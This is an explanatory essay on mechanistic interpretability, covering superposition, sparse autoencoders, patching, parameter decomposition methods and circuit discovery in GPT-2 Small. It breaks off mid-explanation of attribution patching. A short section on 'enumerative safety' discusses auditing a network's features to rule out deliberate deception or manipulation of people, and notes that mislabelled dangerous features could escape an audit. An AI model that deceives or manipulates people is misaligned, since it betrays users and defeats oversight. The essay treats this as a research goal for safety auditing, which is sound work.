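# Interpreting Neural Networks Without Reading Every Parameter: Circuits, Invariants and Abstraction

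## What there is to read in a network, and what reading it costs

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple arithmetic and a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every number in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. The definition doesn't specify how much of the network a person has to examine to reach that understanding, and researchers disagree about this.

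### Parameters, activations and the residual stream

A parameter is a number learned in training that stays fixed while the network runs. Most parameters are weights, which the network multiplies by other numbers, and the rest are mainly biases, which it adds. An activation is a number the network computes while processing a particular input, so it can change from one input to the next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by swapping each token for a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens on the way as a residual stream. Each token position has a running sum that starts as the embedding, and every layer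 adds its output to it:

$$h_{\text{after layer}} = h_{\text{before layer}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Because layers only add, a late layer can use what an early layer put into the stream, unless some layer in between has cancelled it by adding its negative.

The attention output comes from several attention heads in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's stream to another's. Two of a head's parameter matrices determine how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and two more determine what the head copies and in what form, so a researcher can study where the information comes from separately from what is copied. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds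 the output to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a standard test subject for interpretability. Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*, lists 124 million parameters, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and inputs of 1,024 tokens. There are therefore 50,257^10, or about 10^47, possible prompts of ten tokens, and more than 10^4,800 of the full 1,024 tokens. The number of possible prompts matters to the case for accounting for every part of the network.

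GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download), has 1.1 trillion parameters (Shivam, 2026, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). Mistral had released the weights of a model of about the same size five weeks earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Ergo uses only 55 billion parameters on any one token, but which ones it uses varies by token, so a reader cannot ignore the rest. At one parameter a second, reading out GPT-2 Small would take about four years, and reading out Ergo would take about 35,000.

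### Features and superposition

Reading single neurons mostly fails because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of input with no apparent connection. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. Suppose the activations at some point in the network are a list of 1,000 numbers. Each input then gives a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed set of proportions among the 1,000 numbers. How far the point lies along the direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

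One reason a network might not give each feature its own neuron is lack of room. In a transformer, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions, which causes some interference between features.

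Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in a network small enough to draw. The network had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, it stored more than two, no longer all at right angles. A version without the final ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions in both cases.

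The geometry shows why the ReLU and the rarity of features both matter. If five features have directions 72 degrees apart around a circle, a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours, and at a negative value on the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias cancels the 0.31. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present at once, the absent feature registers at 0.62, which the bias no longer cancels, so superposition is worthwhile only when such coincidences are rare.

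Whether large language models do this is less settled than the word's frequency in the literature suggests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis in their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for every feature to have its own neuron.

The usual tool for separating features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations from one place in the network being studied. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, perhaps eight times as long, and its decoder tries to reconstruct h from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z, $\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where D is the decoder and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty pushes most entries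 to zero, so the autoencoder must express each activation as a sum of a few directions. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. If the original network does combine a few features at a time, the autoencoder's directions ought to be those features. A person or a language model then labels each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The reconstruction is never perfect, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the directions may have no causal role in the original network.

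### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a component has a causal role by changing its activation and observing the output. Given the tokens A B C A B, a network that has learned to continue repeated sequences should predict C. In a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs, two heads are enough to do this. A "previous-token head" in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. An "induction head" in the second layer matches the final B to that information and copies C to the output.

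Ablation replaces a component's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. If the account is right, ablating the previous-token head stops information about B from reaching the position of C, so the induction head has nothing to match and the network's preference for C collapses. Patching replaces the activation with its value on another input. For example, we can save the induction head's output at the last position when the network runs on A B D A B, then insert it at the same position in the run on A B C A B. The prediction should now move to D, although the second input contains no D. Patching is more informative here because it shows what the head contributes to the answer, not just that the answer depends on it.

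Faithfulness is how closely a partial account reproduces what the network does. The two heads and the connection between them form a small circuit, and one way to score it is to replace all other activations with reference values. In a made-up example, the full network scores C 8 points above the alternatives. That margin falls to 1 when the two heads are ablated, and to 6 when they run normally and everything else is replaced. By the formulas Barez and colleagues recommend, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, and its sufficiency is 6/8, or 0.75, so a quarter of the effect comes from elsewhere in the network. These scores can change depending on whether the replacement values are zeros, averages or activations from a second input.

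### Three costs

Interpreting a network takes computation and people's time. Everyone who uses the result must also read it, and longer results take more time to read. A method can require little of one of these resources and a prohibitive amount of another.

The plainest description of a network is its parameter file. It is complete and exact, and obtaining it takes no computation beyond the download, but it is too long to be useful to a human reader. Ergo's file is 2.22 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*.

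Circuit-finding methods that use less computation need more checking afterwards. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) patches the connections between a network's components one at a time and discards those that make little difference. Each test needs its own run of the network. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the output's sensitivity to each activation. Testing 10,000 connections this way takes three passes instead of 10,000 runs. However, the method assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change in activation, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination. A careful researcher then has to patch the important connections individually, which offsets some of the saved computer time with human work.

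A sparse autoencoder shortens the description of what a network does on one input but lengthens the description of the network as a whole. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and the autoencoder has 8,000 features, at most 32 of which are active at a time. For a single input, a reader then has at most 32 labelled features to read instead of 1,000 unlabelled numbers. But the encoder and decoder together contain 16 million weights, someone has to label all 8,000 features, and all of this covers only one place in the network.

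Building circuits out of features instead of heads and MLPs involves a similar trade-off. Features are easier to read, so working out what each one does takes less effort. But researchers must first train the feature extractor, and the graphs can have so many nodes and connections that, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers must prune or cluster them to make sense of them. Language models can label the features, which replaces human effort with computation, but labels that no person has checked may be wrong. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections to cut. They usually find smaller circuits, but the result can change with the random starting point and the training settings, so a short description from a single run deserves some suspicion.

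Calling an explanation efficient therefore means little unless we know which resource it saves. Computation is the easiest to measure, but another resource may run out first. Barez and colleagues count researcher time, complicated experiments and slow iteration among the practical burdens of the whole approach.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

An invariant is something that stays the same, but this literature uses the word in at least three ways that are easy to confuse. A network with only two parameters, a and b, is enough to show how they differ. Its output on the inputs x₁ and x₂ is b · a · (x₁ + x₂).

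The network multiplies the sum of its inputs by 6 when a = 2 and b = 3, and also when a = 6 and b = 1. The parameters differ but the product ab is the same, so equivalent networks share ab. Many individual weights in a real transformer can also change without affecting its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model behaves the same if one rotates the whole residual stream and rotates every matrix that interacts with it to match.

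In the idealised setting where each step is infinitely small, training changes the product ab but keeps the difference a² − b² at its starting value, because a² and b² always change at the same rate. This makes a² − b² a conserved quantity. Equivalent networks can have different values of it, such as −5 when a = 2 and b = 3, and 35 when a = 6 and b = 1.

Finally, swap x₁ and x₂. The output stays the same whatever a and b are. This invariance is to a change of input, and one can discover it without looking at any parameters. It still matters for interpretation, because an explanation ought not to change when the network's response doesn't. Barez and colleagues cite work in which some methods for highlighting the important parts of an input gave different results under input transformations that had no effect on the model.

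It is best to use "invariant" on its own for a quantity that equivalent networks share, "conserved quantity" for one that stays constant during training, and "input invariance" for a change to the input that doesn't affect the output.

### Four views and three questions

Some researchers think we understand a network only when we have accounted for every parameter, or for every component into which the parameters divide. Others think the circuit behind a behaviour is enough to understand that behaviour. A more mathematical group would settle for invariants, the quantities that stay the same when one rewrites the parameters without changing the function. And some think a higher-level description is enough, just as one can explain a cash register by the rule for carrying digits without describing its electronics. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Multilevel Interpretability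 of Artificial Neural Networks*, taking it from the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme of levels, though they want every level covered eventually. These groups disagree about whether one can find a short description with less work than reading everything, whether one can safely ignore what it leaves out, and whether a quite different short description would have passed the same tests.

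## The view that every part must be accounted for

Testing can cover only a tiny share of a language model's possible inputs. GPT-2 Small accepts about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, so the results of a billion tests generalize to the remaining prompts only if those prompts resemble the tested ones. People who want an exhaustive reading start from this problem. An exhaustive reading is an interpretation that accounts for every parameter of the network, or for every component into which some method divides the parameters.

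### Why the parameters

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah asked how anyone could understand a neural network over its whole input space without spending an exponential amount of time, since the volume of that space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers can study toy networks with very few inputs, or a large network's behaviour near a single input, but neither approach supports a claim about a large network on all its inputs.

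Olah answers with an analogy to software. Programmers who reverse engineer a compiled program come to understand what it does over an enormous range of inputs, because the code describes the program's behaviour and doesn't get longer as the number of possible inputs grows. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour, if we can learn to read them.

Realistic inputs are a small part of the input space, but they still vary in a huge number of ways. In any photograph, for example, any object could be entering the frame from any side. Olah says he was once quite invested in the objection that we only care about realistic inputs, but he gave it up for this reason.

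He also accepts that the work will be long. He expects it to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and doesn't expect a short explanation at the end. A parameter means nothing by itself, because it only describes how one activation affects another, so researchers first have to divide the activations into understandable features. They can then read each parameter as a link between two features, which might show how strongly evidence of a wheel counts towards the presence of a car.

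Olah's argument shows that the parameters contain the answer, but not that a person who has read them can work it out. The code of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 fits on a page or two and every step is simple arithmetic, yet nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. Reading everything isn't usually how programmers reverse engineer an operating system, since they skip many of the instructions. The argument gives good support to the claim that conclusions about all inputs have to come from the parameters, because testing more inputs can't establish them. It doesn't establish how many of the parameters one has to read.

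### Enumerative safety

Safety is one reason to account for every part of a network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and saw no established way to show this. They suggested identifying every feature in the network and then checking the list for dangerous ones, an approach they called enumerative safety. The list must be complete to show that no feature is dangerous, although a partial list may be enough to find one that is. If a network has a million features and an auditor has examined 99 percent of them, any of the remaining 10,000 could be dangerous.

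They carefully described the complete list as a significant step towards ruling out certain kinds of circuit. A list of features alone wouldn't be enough. A model that can follow a detective novel presumably needs a feature for deception, whether or not it ever deceives a user. The auditor needs to know what that feature connects to, so the list has to include the links. The labels also have to be right, because an auditor would overlook a dangerous feature with a harmless label.

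### Having language models do the reading

The most obvious objection to accounting for every part is the amount of work it takes, and the first reply is to automate that work. In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on text from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score depended on how well these predictions correlated with the real activations. Most explanations scored poorly. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or more.

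The choice of unit was part of the problem, since no short label can fit a polysemantic neuron. Researchers now more often label features or pieces of the parameters, and many check these units with an intruder test. A language model sees a handful of texts, all but one of which activate the same unit, and must pick out the exception. With five texts, guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. The test takes little work because it needs no label, but this also means it can only measure whether a unit responds to one recognisable kind of thing, not whether a description of that thing is correct.

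Automation also requires a fixed list of units to label, which sparse autoencoders don't provide. A larger autoencoder tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting), so the length of the list depends on the autoencoder size the researcher chose. Sparse autoencoders also leave a reconstruction error, which is a serious defect if the list is supposed to be complete.

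### Dividing up the parameters

The second response to the amount of work involved is to divide the parameters into a manageable number of meaningful pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector, θ*, and looks for vectors with the same number of entries, P₁ to P_C, that add up to it. These vectors are called parameter components.

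There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Braun and colleagues use the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of data is the shortest. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. APD is designed to minimise the length of a description of what the network uses on each input, averaged over the training data. This leads to three requirements, each of which becomes a term in the training loss.

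The first is faithfulness to the parameters. The components must sum to the original weights, and the loss is the mean squared difference:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \text{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c\Big)$$

This is stricter than asking for the same behaviour, because two networks with different parameters can behave identically.

The second requirement is minimality, which means that the network should need as few components as possible on any one input. For each input x, the training program runs the original network, then uses a backward pass to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates, adds them together to make a new parameter vector κ(x), and runs the network again with those parameters. The loss is the difference between the two outputs:

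$$L_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

A single component equal to the whole network would satisfy both of these terms, so APD also requires components to be simple. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, which is about as simple as a matrix can be. Ideally the loss would count the total rank of the components in use, but rank only changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. APD instead takes the singular values of each matrix, which measure how strongly it acts along each direction, raises them to a power p below 1, and adds them up. Minimizing this sum pushes the small singular values towards zero.

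Braun and colleagues tried this on networks small enough that they had a good idea of the correct decomposition. One was the toy model of superposition that represents five features with two numbers. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. When only the third feature is present, only the third column matters, so a good decomposition has five components, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition cannot find more than two components in a matrix of this shape. APD found all five. The components it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11 percent too short.

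A harder case was a network with 50 neurons that computed 100 functions of the form y = x + ReLU(x). The network spread each function over several neurons and used each neuron for several functions, so looking at neurons one by one would have revealed little. APD found a component for each function. To check the components, Braun and colleagues ablated half of them at a time. The output hardly changed when they spared the components needed for the input, and the error rose sharply when they didn't. APD also worked when they split the neurons across two layers, though more of the components then mixed two functions.

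APD was impractical for larger networks. Every component is as big as the whole network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. The results also depended on careful tuning, especially of k, the number of components used per input. Nobody knows in advance what that number should be for a real language model.

### Random ablation instead of a fixed number

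Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} \vec{u}_c \vec{v}_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent reads from the direction of a vector v and writes to the direction of a vector u. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which is necessary if the network uses superposition. A mechanism that needs several directions or layers has to be reassembled from its subcomponents afterwards.

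SPD has no k. A set of small trained networks predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (the network can do without it) to 1 (it can't). The training program then multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, and one with g = 0 ends up anywhere between fully off and fully on. The network's output has to stay the same regardless, while a separate penalty pushes every g towards zero. The cheapest solution is to call a subcomponent unimportant only when one can remove any amount of it, in any combination with the other unimportant ones, and leave the output alone.

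On the toy models of superposition, SPD recovered the directions almost perfectly and the lengths to within about 3 percent. It also overturned one of APD's findings. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, APD had split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found a single block of rank 50 that the network used as a whole, and Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k. They had been unsure of the correct decomposition even though they designed the network's task themselves, and nobody will have even that much guidance for a large language model.

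### A decomposition of a small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply parameter decomposition to a complete language model, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of those parameters, but not its embeddings. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes two main changes to SPD.

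VPD also searches for the worst possible ablation instead of relying on random ones alone, which helps expose fake decompositions. For example, a fake decomposition could have one made-up component for every text in the training data, each built to give the right output on its own text and counted as important only there. Keeping just the important component would reproduce the network's output perfectly, but the decomposition would be a lookup table with no information about how the network works. It fails when some of the supposedly unimportant components are switched on, because they interfere with the output. Random ablation checks some of these combinations, and VPD uses gradient ascent to look for the most damaging ones.

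The other change is a penalty that discourages subcomponents from having several unrelated functions. A subcomponent that matters at n positions in a batch of text adds an amount proportional to n · log₂(1 + n). One that matters at 500 positions adds about 4,480 units, whereas two that each matter at 250 add about 3,990 together, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the penalty. The description-length argument is that a subcomponent used often has to be specified to more decimal places, because its rounding errors do damage each time it is used.

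Training could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, were causally important at any one token position. Many had recognisable functions. One responds to the word "it", another responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and the two interact in an attention layer to detect phrases like "it is". Most of the attention subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues examined were spread over several heads, so interpreting each head separately would have split them up.

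The most useful result for enumeration came when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original capacity. By a slightly different count, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, the number of features in use rose roughly in line with capacity. This suggests that the length of VPD's list depends on the network rather than the researcher's settings, although the evidence comes from one small language model and some even smaller ones.

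The decomposition took a lot of compute, but not an absurd amount. Based on the published settings, the original model trained on about 52 billion tokens and the decomposition on about 13 billion. But each decomposition step runs the network several times, and training must also fit the predictor of causal importance, a transformer whose residual stream is more than twice as wide as the original model's.

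### How good the list is

If the list is complete and the importances are right, the network should work about as well with only the important subcomponents switched on. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. They also worked out how far through training the original model was when it reached each loss.

| What stays switched on | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach that loss |
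|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones in full, the rest at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The full set of subcomponents performs nearly as well as the original model. With about 200 subcomponents per position, performance falls to the level the original reached an eighth of the way through its training. That is respectable next to the only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues could find, about 10 percent for a sparse autoencoder replacing a single layer of GPT-4. But the gap is still large for a method whose appeal is that it leaves nothing out.

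The labels also vary in quality. On the intruder test, the subcomponents did about as well as transcoder features once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. But the automated labels for two attention subcomponents left out that these subcomponents respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text, and another label didn't quite fit the texts on which its subcomponent was active. The researchers found these errors by inspecting those subcomponents by hand, which nobody will do for most of a long list.

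Using a label to change the model may be a better test of that label. In a small hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning went better when its author trained only the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of emoticons and changed the output of one so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o". This worked without any training examples. But a conventional fine-tuned add-on did the same job with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples, and Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they chose the task because it suited their method.

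### Larger models

The method's developers announced it in a May 2026 forum post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and judged that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models people care about. A comparison from September gives some reason for doubt. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD and their own method, ASPD, to one weight matrix in each of three pretrained models. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, VPD's subcomponents scored 0.20 on the intruder test, no better than guessing, while ASPD's scored 0.62. The VPD subcomponents were also redundant. The sets of tokens on which each was active had an average pairwise overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

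Cao and colleagues' explanation is plausible, although they have a rival method to promote and VPD's developers might have tuned VPD better. VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, which in a deep network is far from the matrix in question. ASPD learns from the matrix's own output and ties each component to a feature in the activations. When Cao and colleagues added this local signal to VPD, its results improved but still fell short of ASPD's.

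In exchange, ASPD gives up the property that made the approach exhaustive, because its training objective doesn't force the components to add up to the original weights. The components only have to reproduce what the matrix does to the activations that occur in the training text, so they could miss something in the weights that matters only on unusual inputs. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's extra objectives but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. They have results on Qwen-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, but their method no longer supports Olah's inference from the parameters to all possible inputs.

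### Is a list of a million components an understanding?

Suppose these problems are solved. VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in 28 million parameters. If the number of subcomponents grew in proportion, a model with 2.8 billion parameters would have a million, and one with a trillion parameters would have about 360 million. Reading 360 million labels at one per second would take more than eleven years. That is far less than the roughly 32,000 years needed to read a trillion parameters at the same rate, but no one person will do it. Anyone who did would have a label for each subcomponent but not yet an account of how the subcomponents work together.

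The list isn't clearly shorter than the weights either. Each subcomponent of the small model takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix or 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the 9,972 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. Anyone accounting for every part also has to include parameters that turn out to make no difference to what the network computes.

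The standard reply is that nobody needs the whole list at once. Only about 200 subcomponents matter at any position, just as a programmer working on one bug needs only the part of the code that runs. This is a good reply, and it is why the description-length argument counts what the network uses on each input rather than the size of the whole list. But it depends on different inputs using different parts. In the small model, the two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens were important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of all tokens. In the forum post's discussion, a commenter on the developers' side concedes that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if all of them were in use at every position.

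Two hundred is also a fairly large number. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u", which is about as simple a prediction as a language model makes, and the resulting graph had 162 subcomponents. For a slightly longer prompt, they made a graph with only 14. This graph gave the right answer when they switched off everything else, but it failed completely when they searched for damaging combinations of the omitted parts.

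The reply is weakest on claims about all inputs, which matter most to the original argument. Explaining one input at a time supports these claims only if the explanations combine, and they combine only if switching on the parts that matter for one input doesn't disrupt the model's output on others. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving their search more steps to find a harmful combination of unimportant subcomponents. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly irrelevant subcomponents wreck the model's output.

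They don't think a decomposition should survive every such search. In a network with superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise, and the noise from many circuits mostly cancels. A thorough enough search can find ablations that remove only the noise pushing one way, so that the rest adds up. The result reveals little about how the network normally works. They have no settled view of how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which ablations researchers will realistically make and on which inputs. That seems sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but it is much less reassuring for enumerative safety, which was meant to rule out behaviour that might appear only on rare inputs.

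Even the 162-part graph records only how strongly each subcomponent influenced the others on one prompt. It isn't an algorithm, because nobody could use it to compute the model's output without running the model. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanations of the model's behaviour incomplete.

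## The view that a circuit is enough

A researcher can probably explain why a model closed a quotation with the right quote mark without knowing how it completes emoticons. The circuit view generalises from cases like this: to understand one behaviour, you find the components and connections that produce it, work out what each does, and leave the rest of the network unread. You end up with an incomplete account of the network, but you do less work. How much less depends on how much of the network the behaviour uses and how hard that part is to find.

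### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

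A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output, using a technique they called path patching. For each of the model's 144 heads, they replaced what the head sent directly to the output with what it sent on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, while leaving its influence through other heads unchanged. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head was directly helping to produce the answer. They then repeated the procedure to find the heads that these depended on.

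Three "name mover" heads produce the answer. At the end of the sentence, they attend mostly to Mary, drawing most of their information from that position, and copy the name. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's copying matrices. For these heads, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

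The name movers copy Mary rather than John because four "S-inhibition" heads (S is for subject) reduce their attention to John. These four rely on nine other heads that detect that John is repeated. Some of the nine attend directly from the second John to the first. The rest are induction heads and the previous-token heads they rely on. Induction heads would normally copy the token that followed the first John, but here their output mainly gives later heads the position of the first John.

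The remaining ten heads complicate this explanation. Two of them make the correct answer less likely, which Wang and colleagues suggest might help the model avoid confident mistakes. The other eight are backups, which took over the copying when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, so the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 developed the backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them.

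The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, or 18 percent of the model's heads. Wang and colleagues report 1.1 percent because they count each head separately at every token position, and a head in the circuit usually matters at only one or two positions. The lower figure reasonably measures how much of the attention computation on one sentence is relevant, but the higher one is more useful for planning a study of the heads. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which hold twice as many parameters as the heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs active and didn't study them closely, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

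### How good the circuit is

The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference when every other head was fixed at its average activation. A smaller circuit, with no backup or negative heads, did about as well. Several circuits can fit the same behaviour, and we can't choose between these two by faithfulness alone.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. If the full model does much better, it must be using something the circuit lacks. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

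I give more weight to a prediction Wang and colleagues made from the circuit. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second Mary, which their account of the original sentences didn't cover.

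### Testing one connection at a time

Patching takes up much of the work in a study like this. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) divides the process into three steps. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, with prompts that produce it and a way to score it. The researcher then decides what the units are, such as whole attention heads or single neurons, and finally patches repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates only the patching.

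Their main test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small sensibly completes with 18 or a higher number. ACDC also needs a matching set of corrupted prompts that give the model no reason to prefer later years. It then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save all the activations.
2. Start at the output and take one of the connections leading into it. Replace what passes along that connection with the saved value, and run the model on the ordinary prompts.
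3. Compare the predictions with those of the untouched model. If the replacement makes them worse by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After testing every connection into that component, move to the next component back and do the same, until only the input is left.

In symbols, if G is the full model and H is what remains of it, ACDC removes a connection e when

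$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where the first term on each side of the minus sign is a KL divergence between predictions. ACDC tests each connection with all the earlier removals still in place. If two connections do the same job, removing the first makes no difference, so ACDC discards it. The second has now become essential, so it stays. The resulting circuit works but hides the redundancy, and which connection survives depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order did change their results.

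On the dates task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. On the indirect-object task, however, ACDC tended to miss the heads that push against the right answer, and it recovered them only with very small thresholds.

The choice of replacement values also mattered a great deal. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A researcher studying an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which replacement values give the right circuit.

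### Estimating every connection at once

Testing 32,000 connections takes about 32,000 runs over the whole set of prompts, and the number grows with the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that exhaustive patching can be prohibitively expensive for the largest language models. Attribution patching replaces each test with an estimate:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

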